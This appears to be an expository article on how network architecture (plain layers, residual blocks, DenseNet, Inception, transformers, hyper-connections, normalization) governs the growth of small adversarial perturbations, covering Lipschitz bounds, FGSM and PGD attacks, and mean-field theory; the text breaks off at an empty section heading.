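# How neural-network architecture affects the growth and survival of small adversarial perturbations

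## Networks, skip connections and small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a neural network err. It is usually made to the input, but sometimes to the training data or the network's weights. In image recognition, a change too faint for a person to notice can make the network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported such images and, to help explain them, computed how far each layer could stretch a change in its input. Whether a small change fades, persists or grows on its way to the output depends partly on what the layers have learned and partly on the architecture, which includes the number of layers, their sizes and how they are connected.

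### Layers and how they connect

A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and applies an activation function to each result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, which together form the signal that the next layer receives. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) define depth as the number of levels in a network and width as the number of units at each level. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and the width of each layer is its number of filters, or channels.

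Most modern networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the activations. Batch normalization rescales them using averages over many examples. After training, those averages are constant, so the layer scales a small change in each channel by a fixed factor. Layer normalization divides by the spread of each example's own activations, so if a signal and its perturbation have grown together, it shrinks them together.

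In a plain network, a signal reaches each layer only by passing through all the layers before it. The standard example is VGG, an image classifier introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). Its versions have 11 to 19 layers with weights, and the convolutional layers widen from 64 channels to 512.

Plain networks, which have no skip connections, stop improving at some depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained them on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and got an error of 27.94% with 18 layers but 28.54% with 34. They addressed this with residual blocks, x + g(x), in which a skip connection carries the input x past two or three layers (the residual branch g) and adds it to their output. The resulting network, ResNet, had an error of 25.03% with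 34 layers. Identity skip connections have no weights, so the plain and residual versions had the same depth, width and number of parameters. They also measured the layers' outputs on a set of smaller images. The branches of a ResNet generally produced smaller outputs than the corresponding layers of a plain network, and the outputs were smaller in deeper ResNets, which means that each block changes the signal only a little.

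*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proposed DenseNet, which concatenates layer outputs where ResNet adds them. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, which makes L(L+1)/2 direct connections for L layers, or 15 for five. A perturbation in the first layer's output therefore reaches every later layer of the block unchanged, along with the versions transformed by the layers in between. However, transition layers between blocks transform everything, so no unchanged copy of the input passes through the whole network.

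A network can have several routes without any skip connection. The Inception module of Szegedy and colleagues sends its input through four parallel branches, each of which transforms it, and concatenates the results. Three branches use filters of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels, and the fourth uses a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. In the first such module of their 22-layer GoogLeNet, the branches yield 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels.

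The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, uses additive skip connections throughout. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its residual stream as a running sum, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, both take their input from this sum and add their output back to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by adding the negative of what they took in. A skip connection therefore lets a perturbation pass to later layers, but those layers can still cancel it.

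Some recent language models run several residual streams in parallel and mix them with a small matrix at each layer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that the product of these matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model reached an amplification of 3,000 on their worst-case measure. They then required every matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, so that it can only average the streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe large models with this kind of constraint. The constraint is meant to stabilize training, not to resist attacks, and the attention and feed-forward layers can still amplify perturbations.

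### Eight routes through three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out three residual blocks in full to show what skip connections do. Call the input y₀, and let each block compute yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). Substitution gives

y₃ = y₀ + g₁(y₀) + g₂(y₀ + g₁(y₀)) + g₃(y₀ + g₁(y₀) + g₂(y₀ + g₁(y₀))).

At each block the signal can go through the branch or around it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes:

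- around all three branches;
- through g₁ only, g₂ only, or g₃ only;
- through g₁ and g₂, g₁ and g₃, or g₂ and g₃;
- through all three.

A network of three plain layers, g₃(g₂(g₁(y₀))), has only one path from input to output, which goes through all three layers. A network with n residual blocks has 2ⁿ paths, so networks with skip connections are considered multi-path networks.

Most routes are of medium length; in a ResNet with 54 blocks, more than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 branches. Veit and colleagues sampled individual routes and measured the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training, that came back along each one. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the route. They concluded that nearly all the gradient comes through routes of 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all routes. The estimate multiplies the number of routes of each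 length by the average gradient along one of them, so it ignores any cancellation between routes.

They also deleted layers from trained networks. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG-style network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing one block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that the routes through the ResNet do not depend strongly on one another. But deleting a block is a crude change in one place, so the result does not necessarily apply to small, deliberately designed perturbations.

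The picture of eight separate routes is also only approximate, because the branch g₃ acts on a sum, and a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. Dherin and Munn (2025) derived the proper expansion in *On residual network depth*. Its term for a route through g₁ and g₂ applies a linear approximation of g₂ to the output of g₁, and higher terms involve further derivatives. They also note that the routes share their weights, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble. For very small perturbations, the nonlinearity is not a problem, because only the linear approximation matters.

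### Gain, and how to measure it

Near a given input, a layer approximately multiplies a small enough perturbation by a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. Gain is the size of the perturbation after the layer divided by its size before. If the gain is below 1, the layer shrinks the perturbation.

A single layer can amplify perturbations in some directions and attenuate them in others. The table shows the gains for a Jacobian with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25) in a plain layer, in the branch of a residual block, and in the same branch scaled to one tenth.

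| Perturbation | Plain layer | Residual block | Residual block, branch at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| (0.1, 0) | 1.46 | 2.37 | 1.13 |

The plain layer's largest gain in any direction is 2. This is the spectral norm of its matrix, which equals the matrix's largest singular value. In the residual block, a perturbation along the direction that the plain layer shrinks grows instead. A skip connection passes on an unchanged copy of the perturbation, so a residual block can shrink the perturbation only if its branch's output partly cancels that copy. When the branch is weak, like those measured by He and colleagues, all the gains are close to 1.

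For three residual blocks whose branches have Jacobians J₁, J₂ and J₃, the overall Jacobian is (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁), where I is the identity matrix. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) write the gradient of a ResNet as a product of this form in *Skip Connections Matter*. The product expands into eight terms, one for each route through the blocks. If every branch multiplies a particular direction by 0.1, the total gain is 1 + 0.3 + 0.03 + 0.001 = 1.331, where the 1 comes from the route that skips every branch. If each branch multiplies the direction by −0.1 instead, the total gain is 0.729. Three plain layers, each with a gain of 0.1, would have a total gain of only 0.001, but a plain network that weak would lose its signal too, so the smaller gain is not an advantage.

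The Jacobian describes how a network responds to small changes around one input, and it changes when a ReLU unit switches on or off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a linear layer, it equals the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the constant for a whole network can grow exponentially with depth.

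*Intriguing properties of neural networks* points out that a small upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the constant derived by analysis was about a thousand times larger than the one computed empirically. Large ratios of output change to input change did occur, but only in a small neighbourhood around each sample.

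### Three points of entry

The most familiar perturbation changes the input at test time, when the weights are fixed. It enters at the first layer and passes through the rest of the network.

A perturbation can also enter through the weights, because of a hardware fault, rounding or tampering. If a layer receives a signal h and its weight matrix W becomes W + E, the product Wh shifts by Eh. This shift then passes through the later layers like any other perturbation. Earlier layers do not act on the shift, but they affect its size because they determine h. A change to the weights applies to every input, whereas an attacker who perturbs images has to perturb each one.

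Poisoned training data, by contrast, changes the network's weights during training, so the trained network may fail even on inputs nobody has altered. Amplification through fixed layers does not explain this kind of failure. It becomes relevant only when the attacker also alters the test input, as in a backdoor attack, where a particular pattern triggers a hidden behaviour.

### Size limits and attacks

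An attack needs a size limit, since a large enough change turns one picture into another. The L2 size of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. In high dimensions, the L2 size can be much larger than the L-infinity size. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. The experiments of Wu and colleagues allowed each number to change by up to 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If every number changes by 16, the L-infinity size is 16 and the L2 size is about 6,200.

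*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) explains adversarial examples as the result of many tiny input changes adding up. Suppose a single unit multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. An attacker can use the gradient to find which direction to move each input to raise the sum. If every input moves by 0.01 in that direction, and all 150,528 weights have magnitude 0.1, the sum rises by about 150. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.4.

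The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) with respect to the input. It then changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient before each one and bringing the result back into the allowed range whenever it leaves. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, one network misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

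That success suggested that networks behave almost linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea by tracing where a network switches from one linear piece to another. Clean images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The Jacobian at the clean image is therefore only a first approximation to the effect of a realistically sized attack, and it is less accurate in the attack direction than in a random one.

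Adversarial training is the usual defence. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) formulates it as minimizing a model's average loss when each example carries the permitted perturbation that maximizes its loss. Finding that perturbation exactly is rarely feasible, so practitioners approximate it with an attack such as PGD. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and size limit, also depends on the attack, so a stronger one may lower it.

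### Size relative to what

A perturbation's size inside a network matters mainly relative to the size of the signal. Suppose a signal of length 10 carries a perturbation of length 0.1, or 1%. A layer that doubles both has a gain of 2, but the perturbation is still 1% of the signal. Another layer might shrink the signal to 1 and leave the perturbation at 0.1. Its gain on the perturbation is only 1, but the perturbation is now 10% of the signal. If a normalization layer then restores the signal to length 10, the perturbation grows to 1. It is therefore useful to call a perturbation retained when it reaches later layers at a similar size relative to the signal.

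A perturbation changes the predicted class only if it moves the input across a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes have equal scores. If the correct class leads by 0.5, and changing the input can alter this lead by at most 2 per unit of length, then no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can change the prediction. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten raises the network's Lipschitz constant tenfold, but it also raises the lead tenfold, so the safe distance is still 0.25. The predictions and adversarial examples stay the same. Two architectures can therefore differ greatly in gain only because their outputs are scaled differently.

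*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* includes an experiment that searches for the smallest step that fools AlexNet, an early image classifier, on each sample. Steps in the direction associated with the local Lipschitz constant worked better than steps in most other directions. For long steps, however, the output changed far less per unit of input than the constant would suggest, so the constant was a poor measure of how weak the network was.

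## Worst-case bounds for plain and multi-path networks

A worst-case bound limits how much a perturbation can grow or shrink, for any input and any perturbation direction. The simplest bounds need only the norms of the weight matrices and how the layers are connected. They show clearly what a skip connection changes, though a particular network can behave very differently from its worst case.

### Plain networks

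Take two inputs, x and x + d, and write ‖d‖ for the length of the perturbation d. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant L₁, the two signals leave it at most L₁‖d‖ apart. The second layer lets them be at most L₂L₁‖d‖ apart, and so on. Suppose each layer multiplies by a matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The bias shifts both signals equally and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so only the spectral norms remain:

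Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, credit this approach to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

The bound multiplies one factor per layer, so depth can make it very large or very small. With 50 layers of norm 1.1, a perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 117. With 50 layers of norm 0.9, it shrinks to at most 0.005 of its original size. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* computed these factors, called Lipschitz constants, for two trained image classifiers. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have constants of 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1, and their product is about 2,500. GoogLeNet has 21 levels if each Inception module counts as two. None of its levels has a constant above 7.7, but the product is 9.67 ×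 10¹².

A plain layer can erase a perturbation completely, so there is no corresponding lower bound above zero. A weight matrix with fewer rows than columns sends some directions to zero, and a ReLU unit whose input stays negative outputs zero with or without the perturbation.

A layer doesn't have to shrink or amplify a perturbation. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, has a gain of exactly 1 in every direction. Scattering networks, which use fixed wavelet filters instead of learned ones, have a Lipschitz constant of 1 at any depth, and developers can also train networks to obey a similar limit.

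### Residual blocks

For a residual block x + g(x), let r be the Lipschitz constant of the branch g. The perturbation d leaves the block as d + e, where e = g(x + d) − g(x) is the change in the branch's output. The length of e is at most r‖d‖. By the triangle inequality, the length of d + e lies between ‖d‖ − ‖e‖ and ‖d‖ + ‖e‖, so if r is below 1,

1 − r ≤ gain ≤ 1 + r.

*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves both the upper and lower bounds, and uses the lower bound to show that the block's inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − r).

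The lower bound limits how much a residual block can shrink a perturbation. If r = 0.05, the branch can change the perturbation by at most 5% of its length, so at least 95% of that length remains after the block. A plain layer with the same constant would leave at most 5%. Over 50 such residual blocks, the total gain lies between 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives a procedure for recovering the block's input from its output y: guess x, replace the guess with y − g(x), and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most r, so with r = 0.05 five rounds reduce it by a factor of more than three million. A stack of such blocks can be inverted one block at a time, so two different inputs never produce the same output, and no perturbation disappears entirely.

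A residual block is guaranteed to preserve some of a perturbation only if r < 1. If g(x) = −x, for example, then r = 1 and the block outputs zero for every input. Ordinary training does not enforce this condition, and once r reaches 1, only the upper bound is informative. A ResNet classifier also has layers outside its residual blocks, including a final layer with far fewer outputs than inputs, and these can erase a perturbation that the blocks preserved.

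The bound also applies to a perturbation's absolute length rather than its length relative to the signal. For example, a branch that adds the same vector to every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the block's gain is exactly 1 and the perturbation keeps its length. But if the signal has length 10 and the added vector has length 10 at right angles to it, the signal grows to 14.1, and a perturbation that was 1% of the signal is now 0.7%.

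The upper bound depends mainly on the sum of the branch constants, ρ, rather than the number of blocks. If each of n blocks has the constant r = ρ/n, the total gain is at most (1 + ρ/n)ⁿ, which is always below e^ρ. Fifty blocks with r = 0.05 and 500 blocks with r = 0.005 both have ρ = 2.5, so either network can amplify a perturbation by a factor of at most 12.2. He et al. found smaller branch outputs in deeper ResNets, which would fit r shrinking with depth, but a branch with small outputs can still be highly sensitive to its input.

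### The cross term

A range of 0.08 to 11.5 is wide. The squared length of the perturbation after a block shows where the width comes from:

‖d + e‖² = ‖d‖² + 2 d·e + ‖e‖².

The cross term, 2 d·e, depends on the angle between the perturbation and the change it causes in the branch. For r = 0.05, the last term adds at most 0.0025 ‖d‖², while the cross term can add or subtract up to 0.1 ‖d‖², 40 times as much. The table assumes that ‖e‖ has its maximum value, 0.05 ‖d‖, in every branch and that the angle is the same at every block.

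| Cosine of the angle between d and e | Gain of one block | Gain of 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.950 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | 0.976 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1.001 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.006 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.026 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.050 | 11.5 |

If the cross term is zero in all 50 blocks, the perturbation grows by at most about 6%. Zero-mean random weights make the cross term zero on average, so typical growth in an untrained network can be far below the worst case.

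For a small perturbation, e is roughly Jd, where J is the branch's Jacobian, so an adversary can look for a d that makes d·Jd large rather than use a typical direction. But the adversary chooses the direction only once, at the input. The perturbation would grow by a factor of 11.5 only if all 50 branches stretched that same direction by the full 5%, and whether they come close depends on what the network has learned.

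### Concatenation and averaging

DenseNet joins signals by concatenation, so x becomes the longer list (x, g(x)) and the perturbation becomes (d, e). The two parts occupy separate coordinates, which removes the cross term:

‖(d, e)‖² = ‖d‖² + ‖e‖².

The gain at the join therefore lies between 1 and √(1 + r²). The lower bound holds however large r is, because the output always contains an intact copy of d. Fifty joins with r = 0.05 have a total gain of at most 1.06, the same as 50 residual blocks with no cross term.

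The cross term can return at the next layer, which multiplies the two parts, d and e, by its weights A and B and adds the results to get Ad + Be. Ad and Be can cancel or reinforce each other. If they cancel in one layer of a DenseNet, the other layers of the block still have access to the copy of d.

An Inception module does not include its input x in its output, and its gain can be zero. For K branches with constants r₁, …, r_K, the squared gain is at most r₁² + … + r_K². Four branches with constant 1 can therefore at most double a perturbation's length.

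Suppose a network averages the outputs of K parallel branches. If a fault in one branch's weights shifts that branch's output by e, the average shifts by e/K. If independent random errors of similar size affect every branch, the error in the average is typically smaller than a single branch's error by a factor of √K.

An input perturbation is different, because it reaches all the branches at once. If each branch's output changes by a length a, and any two of these changes have cosine c, the average changes by

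a √(1/K + (1 − 1/K)c).

If a perturbation changes the output of each of ten branches by a vector of length a, and the cosine between every pair of changes is c, the average of the outputs changes by 0.32a when the changes are at right angles (c = 0), 0.74a when c is 0.5, and a when they all point the same way (c = 1). Averaging helps only to the extent that the branches respond differently, and an attacker will look for a perturbation that changes them all in similar ways.

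Adding K branches without dividing by K does not protect against a fault in even one of them. The change in the sum can also be K times as large as the change in each branch. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* accounts for this by multiplying each filter's squared contribution by K wherever K channels merge by addition.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream of a transformer with n parallel streams. Xie and colleagues use four. If the rows of X are the streams, one layer computes

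X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X).

H_pre forms a weighted combination of the streams as the input to the attention or feed-forward layer F, and H_post distributes the output of F back over the streams. H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams directly. The skip connection in an ordinary residual network has a gain of exactly 1, whereas the gain of this direct path over many layers is the gain of the product of the H_res matrices, which can grow or shrink exponentially.

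Dropping the mixing would remove the danger but also most of the benefit. In preliminary experiments, mixing alone lowered the training loss by 0.022, while all three maps together lowered it by 0.027. The loss also jumped at around 12,000 training steps in the 27-billion-parameter model where the product reached an amplification of about 3,000.

The manifold-constrained form, mHC, which Xie and colleagues published in December 2025, makes H_res doubly stochastic (nonnegative, with rows and columns that sum to one). Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. A permutation only reorders the streams, so it preserves a vector's length, and an average of length-preserving maps cannot increase that length. The spectral norm of H_res is therefore at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because a vector with the same value in every stream passes through unchanged. Products of doubly stochastic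 matrices are doubly stochastic, so the same bound holds at any depth.

*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) splits the signal into the mean across streams and the deviations from it. Mixing preserves the mean exactly and cannot amplify the deviations. For example, if a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) mixes two streams at every layer, a perturbation of (1, 1) stays the same, while (1, −1) becomes (0.8, −0.8) after one layer and is nearly gone after 50. A perturbation of (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so it ends up close to (0.5, 0.5). If a network starts by copying its input into every stream, an input perturbation lies entirely in the mean, and mixing does not reduce it.

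Xie and colleagues enforce the constraint approximately by making all entries positive and then rescaling columns and rows in turn for 20 rounds. This reduced the peak amplification of the product to about 1.6. They measure amplification as the largest sum of absolute values in any row for the forward signal, or in any column for the gradient. For a single 4 × 4 matrix, a largest row sum of 3,000 means the spectral norm is between 1,500 and 6,000.

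In practice the models mix very little. Liu and colleagues trained mHC and two variants in a 28-layer language model and found that the largest entry in a row of the mixing matrix was typically between 0.9 and 1 and almost always on the diagonal. They suggest that the models learn to mix little because mixing shrinks differences between streams that the models need. Even slight mixing still accumulates across layers. If each diagonal entry is 0.98 and the rest of each row is spread evenly over the other three streams, these differences shrink by 2.7% per layer and to about a quarter of their original size over 50 layers.

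None of this limits F. In mHC, each entry of H_pre can be almost 1 and each entry of H_post almost 2. With four streams, a perturbation shared by all of them can enter F at up to four times its size in one stream, and F's output can return to every stream almost doubled. If F has Lipschitz constant r, the gain of the whole layer can approach 1 + 8r. For r = 0.05 that is 1.4, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary residual block. If the entries of H_pre are 1/4 and those of H_post are 1, the bound for a shared perturbation is 1 + r, the same as for an ordinary residual block.

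This gap caused problems in training *Motif 3*, a language model with 314 billion parameters. Values of H_post above 1 repeatedly amplified the layers' outputs, and very large activations built up with depth. The developers gradually lowered the upper limit on H_post from 2 to 1 during pretraining. The problem was the size of the signal, not an attack. Xie and colleagues tested mHC on loss, gradients and language benchmarks, so their amplification figures are evidence about the direct route between streams, not about robustness.

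### Normalization

The product bound needs a factor for every layer, including normalization. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows how much the normalization factors can matter in plain networks with orthogonal weights, no activation function and batch normalization after each layer. Each weight matrix has spectral norm 1, so the product of these norms is also 1. Yet for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at least C e^{γm}, where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m.

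Their network processes a whole batch as a matrix with one row per example and one column per channel, and normalization rescales every column to length 1. Suppose two channels have almost the same values for every example. An orthogonal layer can replace them with their scaled sum and difference. If the difference column has length 0.01, normalization stretches it to length 1 and magnifies any small change within it about a hundredfold.

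The proof tracks isotropy, which measures how evenly the columns' directions are spread. Isotropy is 1 when the columns are at right angles to each other and 0 when some column is a linear combination of the others.

1. Start with a batch whose columns are almost parallel, so that its isotropy is tiny but not zero.
2. Make a second batch by deleting the weakest independent direction of the first. The distance between the two is exponentially small in the depth m.
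3. At each layer, choose an orthogonal matrix that, together with normalization, multiplies the first batch's isotropy by at least a fixed factor above 1. Such a matrix exists as long as the isotropy is below a chosen ceiling.
4. The second batch can never regain the missing direction, because neither multiplying by a matrix nor rescaling columns creates one.

After m layers, the first batch is well spread out and the second still has no component along one direction, so the two batches are at least a fixed distance apart. Dividing that distance by the exponentially small starting distance gives the exponential bound.

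The same argument works for weights. Soleymani and colleagues fix the input and put scaled copies of the two batches into the first layer's weight matrix. Two networks that differ by an exponentially small amount in that layer then produce clearly different outputs. Adding a suitable linear classifier turns the result for inputs into an adversarial example. The network classifies the clean input with a margin that does not shrink with depth, but an exponentially small perturbation changes the predicted class.

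The results extend to normalization that subtracts the mean and to networks with ReLU. The ReLU version shifts all activations to keep them positive, so no unit ever switches off.

These cases are rare. In the experiments, the distance between the constructed pairs grew exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs even the 95th percentile of the growth stayed nearly flat. Soleymani and colleagues also note that earlier work had ruled out this kind of explosion for linear activations when the input batch meets suitable full-rank conditions. The normalization in the theorem computes its scale from the current batch, as it does during training. A trained classifier normally uses fixed scales, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

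They also tested a prediction on a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Most of the variation in such an image, viewed as a matrix of pixels, lies in a few directions. Noise that added new directions lowered accuracy much more than noise of equal energy that stayed within the existing ones. This fits the theory only loosely, because each row of the theorem's matrix is a different example, while each row here is a row of pixels in one image.

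Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization*, proved that networks without normalization can also have exponentially large Lipschitz constants, with respect to either inputs or weights, so removing normalization does not guarantee avoiding them. Than describes normalization as a way of controlling a network's capacity. This result is compatible with the one for normalized networks because both are about what can happen for some choice of weights.

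### Why the bounds are loose

Multiplying norms assumes that each layer receives the perturbation in the direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of their norms is 4, but together they leave every perturbation unchanged. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes the gap between calculated and measured Lipschitz constants mainly to this mismatch between layers and to the tendency of ReLU and max pooling to bring signals closer together.

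For AlexNet, the product bound is about 2,500, while the largest local constant at any of 500 images was 1.44. Among a million random pairs of images, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.007. GoogLeNet's largest ratio was 0.048, against a bound of 9.67 × 10¹². The random-pair ratios exaggerate how loose the bounds are, and the local constant is a fairer comparison, because random photographs are far apart while an attack makes a small change to a single image.

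Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier measurements in which the product bound was too high by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. They trace the looseness to several features of networks:

- **Inactive units.** If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound from x to z is a million. But y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0.
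- **Biases.** These determine where each unit is steepest. If many units are steepest at the same input, their slopes can add up, and otherwise they may cancel. Changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the number of units, while the bound stays the same.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. It can make the product bound as large as one likes.

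Tighter methods account for some of this. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipSDP, which uses the fixed limits on the slope of an activation function such as ReLU. It expresses these limits as a quadratic constraint, then solves a semidefinite program (an optimization problem over matrices) to bound the whole network. For example, adding the largest slopes of the two units in ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) gives a bound of 5. Using the fact that each ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1 reduces the bound to 3. The true constant is 1, because the function equals x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

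Kuang and colleagues compared methods on a three-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. A method based on semidefinite programming lowered it to 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Finding a better scaling of the units achieved more than half of that improvement on its own, lowering the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Semidefinite methods of this kind still leave out the biases, so their bounds can also be very loose.

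A tighter bound certifies a larger safe distance. Abuduweili and Liu use the rule that if the correct class leads by m and the network's Lipschitz constant is L, no perturbation of L2 size up to 0.71 m/L can change the prediction. For a lead of 1, the three bounds on the digit network guarantee safety up to 0.026, 0.040 and 0.032 respectively. The actual distance to the nearest adversarial example may be much greater.

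Ranking architectures by their bounds is even riskier. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a bound for each of four image classifiers and ranked them, from least to most robust, as DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, a transformer with 12 attention heads. They call this ranking a theoretical trend that weights, training and data can override. The table gives the main factor in each formula and the formula's value if every weight matrix has norm 1.

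| Network | Factor for each layer or block | Bound if all norms are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ‖W‖ | 1 |
| ResNet18 | 1 + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ | about 2,000 |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 + √12 ‖W_V‖‖W_O‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ | about 7 × 10⁸ |
| DenseNet121 | 1 + ‖W‖ | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

With equal norms, VGG16 has the smallest bound and the transformer the second largest. Zhang and colleagues give a different order. The formulas also differ in how tight they are. Using the concatenation rule √(1 + ‖W‖²) at each join would reduce DenseNet121's bound to about 5 × 10⁸. The transformer's formula adds the attention and feed-forward terms, but the two act in sequence, so a strict bound would multiply (1 + attention term) by (1 + feed-forward term) and be larger.

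Zhang and colleagues report that their ranking largely agrees with experiments, in which DenseNet121 was the least robust and ViT-B-16 among the most robust. The connections alone cannot explain this agreement, which must depend on the trained weights, including their norms and how closely the directions one layer stretches align with those the next layer stretches.

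## Theory of networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are usually drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. Averaging over them gives the typical gain of a layer, which can be far below the worst case. In a wide ReLU network with 20 layers and a standard weight scale, the product of the layers' spectral norms is about a billion, yet the mean squared gain of the whole network is 1.

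### Average gain

Consider a layer with N inputs and N units, whose weights are independent and have variance σ_w²/N. Mean-field theory follows a small perturbation d through the layer:

1. Each unit multiplies the N entries of d by its weights and adds the results. The variances add up as well, so the change in the unit's sum h has variance σ_w²‖d‖²/N.
2. The activation function φ multiplies this change by its slope at h, φ′(h).
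3. The squared length of the new perturbation is the sum of N squared changes. On average it equals σ_w² E[φ′(h)²] ‖d‖², where E is the average over units.

The mean squared gain is therefore

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(h)²].

In a wide layer, the sum in step 3 has so many terms that it stays close to its average, so a single number describes the layer. The calculation treats the change in a unit as independent of h, which is accurate for a perturbation at right angles to the signal. In a high-dimensional space, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the signal.

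The factors multiply across layers, as in the worst-case bound, so perturbations grow or shrink exponentially with depth unless χ is 1. Backpropagated gradients grow or shrink by the same factor.

For ReLU, the slope is 1 in about half of the units and 0 in the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2. He initialization, the usual choice for ReLU networks, sets σ_w² = 2, which makes χ = 1. The older LeCun initialization sets σ_w² = 1, which makes χ = 1/2 and the typical gain 0.707. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so its slope is close to zero for large positive or negative sums. Its χ therefore depends on the size of the sums, which depends on the biases as well as the weights.

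*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) described two phases, order and chaos, separated by a sharp transition. In an ordered network (χ below 1), any two inputs end up pointing in the same direction after enough layers. In a chaotic network (χ above 1), even two nearly identical inputs move apart until they reach a fixed angle.

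*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) linked the phases to training. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase, and a random network is trainable only if information can travel through its full depth. At the boundary between the phases, one of the depth scales that limit this travel becomes infinite, so very deep plain networks need χ close to 1 to be trainable. But at χ = 1, a typical small perturbation also reaches the output with its original length.

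ReLU networks without biases are a special case, because each layer multiplies the squared lengths of both the signal and the perturbation by about σ_w²/2. The perturbation therefore stays nearly the same size relative to the signal, whatever the weight scale. With biases, the two no longer scale together. If χ is below 1, the perturbation shrinks with depth while the biases keep adding to the signal.

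### Adding skip connections

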